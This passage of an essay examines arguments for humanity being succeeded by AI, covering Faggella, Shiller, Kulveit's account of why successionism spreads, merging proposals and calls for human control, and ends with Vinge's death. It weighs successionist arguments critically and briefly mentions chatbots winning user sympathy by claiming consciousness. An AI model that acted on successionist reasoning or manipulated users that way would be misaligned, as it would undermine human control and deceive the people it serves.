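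Faggella is rude about the prospect of humans never being succeeded. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Jan Kulveit, 2025) quotes his remark that "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life" and his description of a being "above man as man is above rodents".

The comparison with rodents contains a serious argument. Most people think that a human life matters more than a mouse's, and the reason they usually give is the richness of human thought and feeling. If that is the reason, a mind with far richer thoughts and feelings should matter more than a human. Anyone who rejects this seems to be favouring their own species only because they belong to it.

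However, the argument shows at most that such a mind would have great value. A further argument is needed to show that it may replace anyone, just as a brilliant tenant has no right to a dull neighbour's flat. Replacement would be tempting if there were room for only one kind of mind, but a civilisation with the resources of a galaxy could presumably leave one planet to humans.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argued for replacement on a single planet in a 2017 paper that Torres quotes. He starts from the principle that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires only a small sacrifice. One way might be to "engineer our extinction" and devote the Earth's resources to artificial creatures with better lives. Shiller calls the argument speculative. Its weakest premise is that the sacrifice would be small, because a generation that agreed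 to be the last would give up its grandchildren and much of the purpose of its work, even if nobody harmed it.

Successionists need not want to maximise anything. A comment under *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares humanity to a forest. The commenter would be happy to see an improved forest replace many poorer ones, but not all of them, because variety has value too. The commenter's example of a succession that doesn't push any quantity to infinity is replacing every human with a copy of one AI model. This would avoid filling the universe with some pointless substance, but the copies would have much less variety than the people they replaced, so the commenter's reason for sparing some forests is also a reason to spare humans.

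Somebody then has to choose the successors' traits. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, suggest that people might entrust the selection to an algorithm. Torres objects to this kind of project, calling it "digital eugenics", a phrase borrowed from the physicist Max Tegmark. A simpler difficulty is that an algorithm able to judge what makes a mind worth having would already need good values, and its makers would have to know it had them before relying on its choice.

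### Kulveit on why the idea spreads

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, tries to explain the appeal of these ideas without first deciding whether they are true. He begins with a conflict among people who build AI. They want to think of themselves as good, but they are working to bring much more powerful minds closer, and they know the argument that such minds would probably not stay under human control. Other people are sad about becoming obsolete, frightened of catastrophe, anxious to be on the winning side, or used to thinking that technical progress makes life better.

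Kulveit thinks that people constantly recombine old ideas, and that a combination spreads if it relieves this kind of tension. Successionism can relieve all of it, because a builder who adopts it becomes the hero of a good story with a certain ending. He sorts the available materials roughly as follows:

- Some ideas make humans seem less worth saving, such as guilt about the environment.
- Others raise the standing of the machines, by calling them conscious or calling them our children.
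- Others present the outcome as destiny.
- A last group celebrates power and the victory of the strong.

He adds that AI systems can now spread such ideas themselves. Some chatbot personalities win users' sympathy by claiming to be conscious, and companies train others to deny it.

This is a plausible account of motives, but Kulveit offers examples instead of measurements, and not all of them fit. He illustrates the celebration of power with a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen insists that people "will always be the masters of technology". Somebody who believes that does not expect machines to take over. Kulveit also admits that successionism is a less common way to relieve the tension than telling oneself that the risk is low or that the good side should build AI first.

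The larger objection is that anyone's beliefs can be explained by their motives in this way. Someone afraid of being replaced has a strong motive to believe that humans are special, and a safety researcher may enjoy being the hero who saves humanity. A comforting belief can still be true, so Kulveit's account is most useful as a warning to check one's reasoning when a conclusion is pleasant. Vinge gave Yudkowsky nearly the same warning in 1998, about ideologies that call one outcome both good and certain.

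Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and he puts his direct arguments in an appendix. The best of them is that it is too early to decide on a handover, because nobody understands consciousness or value well enough and the decision could be impossible to reverse. Humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and might one day decide after long reflection to hand over to something else. He accuses successionists of defending a modest claim, that some succession might eventually be good, and then acting as though they had defended the successions likely to happen if nobody intervenes.

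A successionist can reply that waiting is not possible. If Sutton's first step is right, no authority exists that could hold everyone back while humanity grows wiser. The reply may be correct, but it addresses whether anyone can prevent an early handover, not whether one would be good.

Kulveit's other strong argument is about legitimacy. Most people want their own children to inherit the world, so he thinks replacing humanity would in practice require force or trickery. Sutton would answer that AIs are children too. But parents usually decide to have children, and they don't expect their house to be inherited by something made by a company they have never dealt with. Sutton insists that change be voluntary, so he and Kulveit ought to agree on this point.

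### Merging, yielding and keeping control

Technology leaders have tended to speak more warmly of merging with machines than of giving way to them. Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post that humans could either create digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out how to merge with it. According to Torres, Altman was one of 25 people who signed up the following year to have their brains preserved by a company called Nectome, and he expected people to digitise minds within his lifetime. Altman, like Vinge, saw merging as the alternative to being left behind. If the merged beings eventually replaced all ordinary humans, Torres would still call the result terminal extinction.

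The investor Peter Thiel gave a less clear-cut answer in 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reports that Thiel began with "Uh" and then "Well, I don't know", and that Douthat remarked on the hesitation. Thiel then said yes, and argued for transforming human beings much more radically than medicine does now. He may have hesitated because he wanted to know whether a transformed human race would count as enduring, which is a fair question, though the pause looks sinister in print.

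In "The 'Merge' With AI Has Already Begun", published in The Nation in July 2026, Torres warns that people are getting used to a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity. Vinge also thought amplification was already under way when he wrote, but he was mostly pleased about it. Neither writer's merger yet comes near the best case in Vinge's 1993 essay, because a person who consults a chatbot all day still communicates with it at the speed of speech or typing.

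Governments have talked more about control than about survival or merging. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on human control of AI, rejecting the transfer of power that Sutton considers inevitable. If such an agreement worked, it would also disprove the first step of Sutton's argument, because humanity would have a common view on at least one large matter.

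A promise of human control does not specify who will count as human, though. Vinge's stay-behinds are alive and well treated, but they have no control, or only the appearance of it. Amplified people might keep full control of every machine on Earth and still leave everyone else powerless. Whether that would keep the promise depends on whether amplified people count as human.

### Vinge's death

Vinge, who had Parkinson's disease, died in La Jolla, California, on 20 March 2024, aged 79. Announcing his friend's death, David Brin wrote that some people had accused Vinge of the sin of optimism. Brin remembered him as a writer who showed people overcoming their problems, and who liked to ask what would happen if they succeeded and whether that would be the end of it. The 1993 essay has a similar mood, since the trouble in it continues after every wish has come true.

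More's tribute is warmer about the future than Vinge usually was. More praises Vinge for imagining the coming world "so boldly and imaginatively" and quotes him on the human race leaving centre stage, but doesn't mention physical extinction. His main regret is that, as far as he knew, Vinge had not arranged to have his body frozen in the hope of later revival. More was partly upset with himself for not pressing him, though he accepted that Vinge knew about the procedure and had made his choice. This regret suggests that More did not see Vinge only as someone who had predicted a disaster.

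The tribute also reprints Vinge's thoughts from 1997 on art after the Singularity. He pointed out that before the invention of writing, almost every insight was new to the people who had it, whereas modern artists work knowing everything that came before. The first posthumans would be beginners again, because Homer and Shakespeare could not have done anything that needed more than human ability. Vinge thought that creativity might be among their greatest pleasures, and that they would still have emotions, perhaps spread across several identities at once. He expected later minds to far surpass their work.
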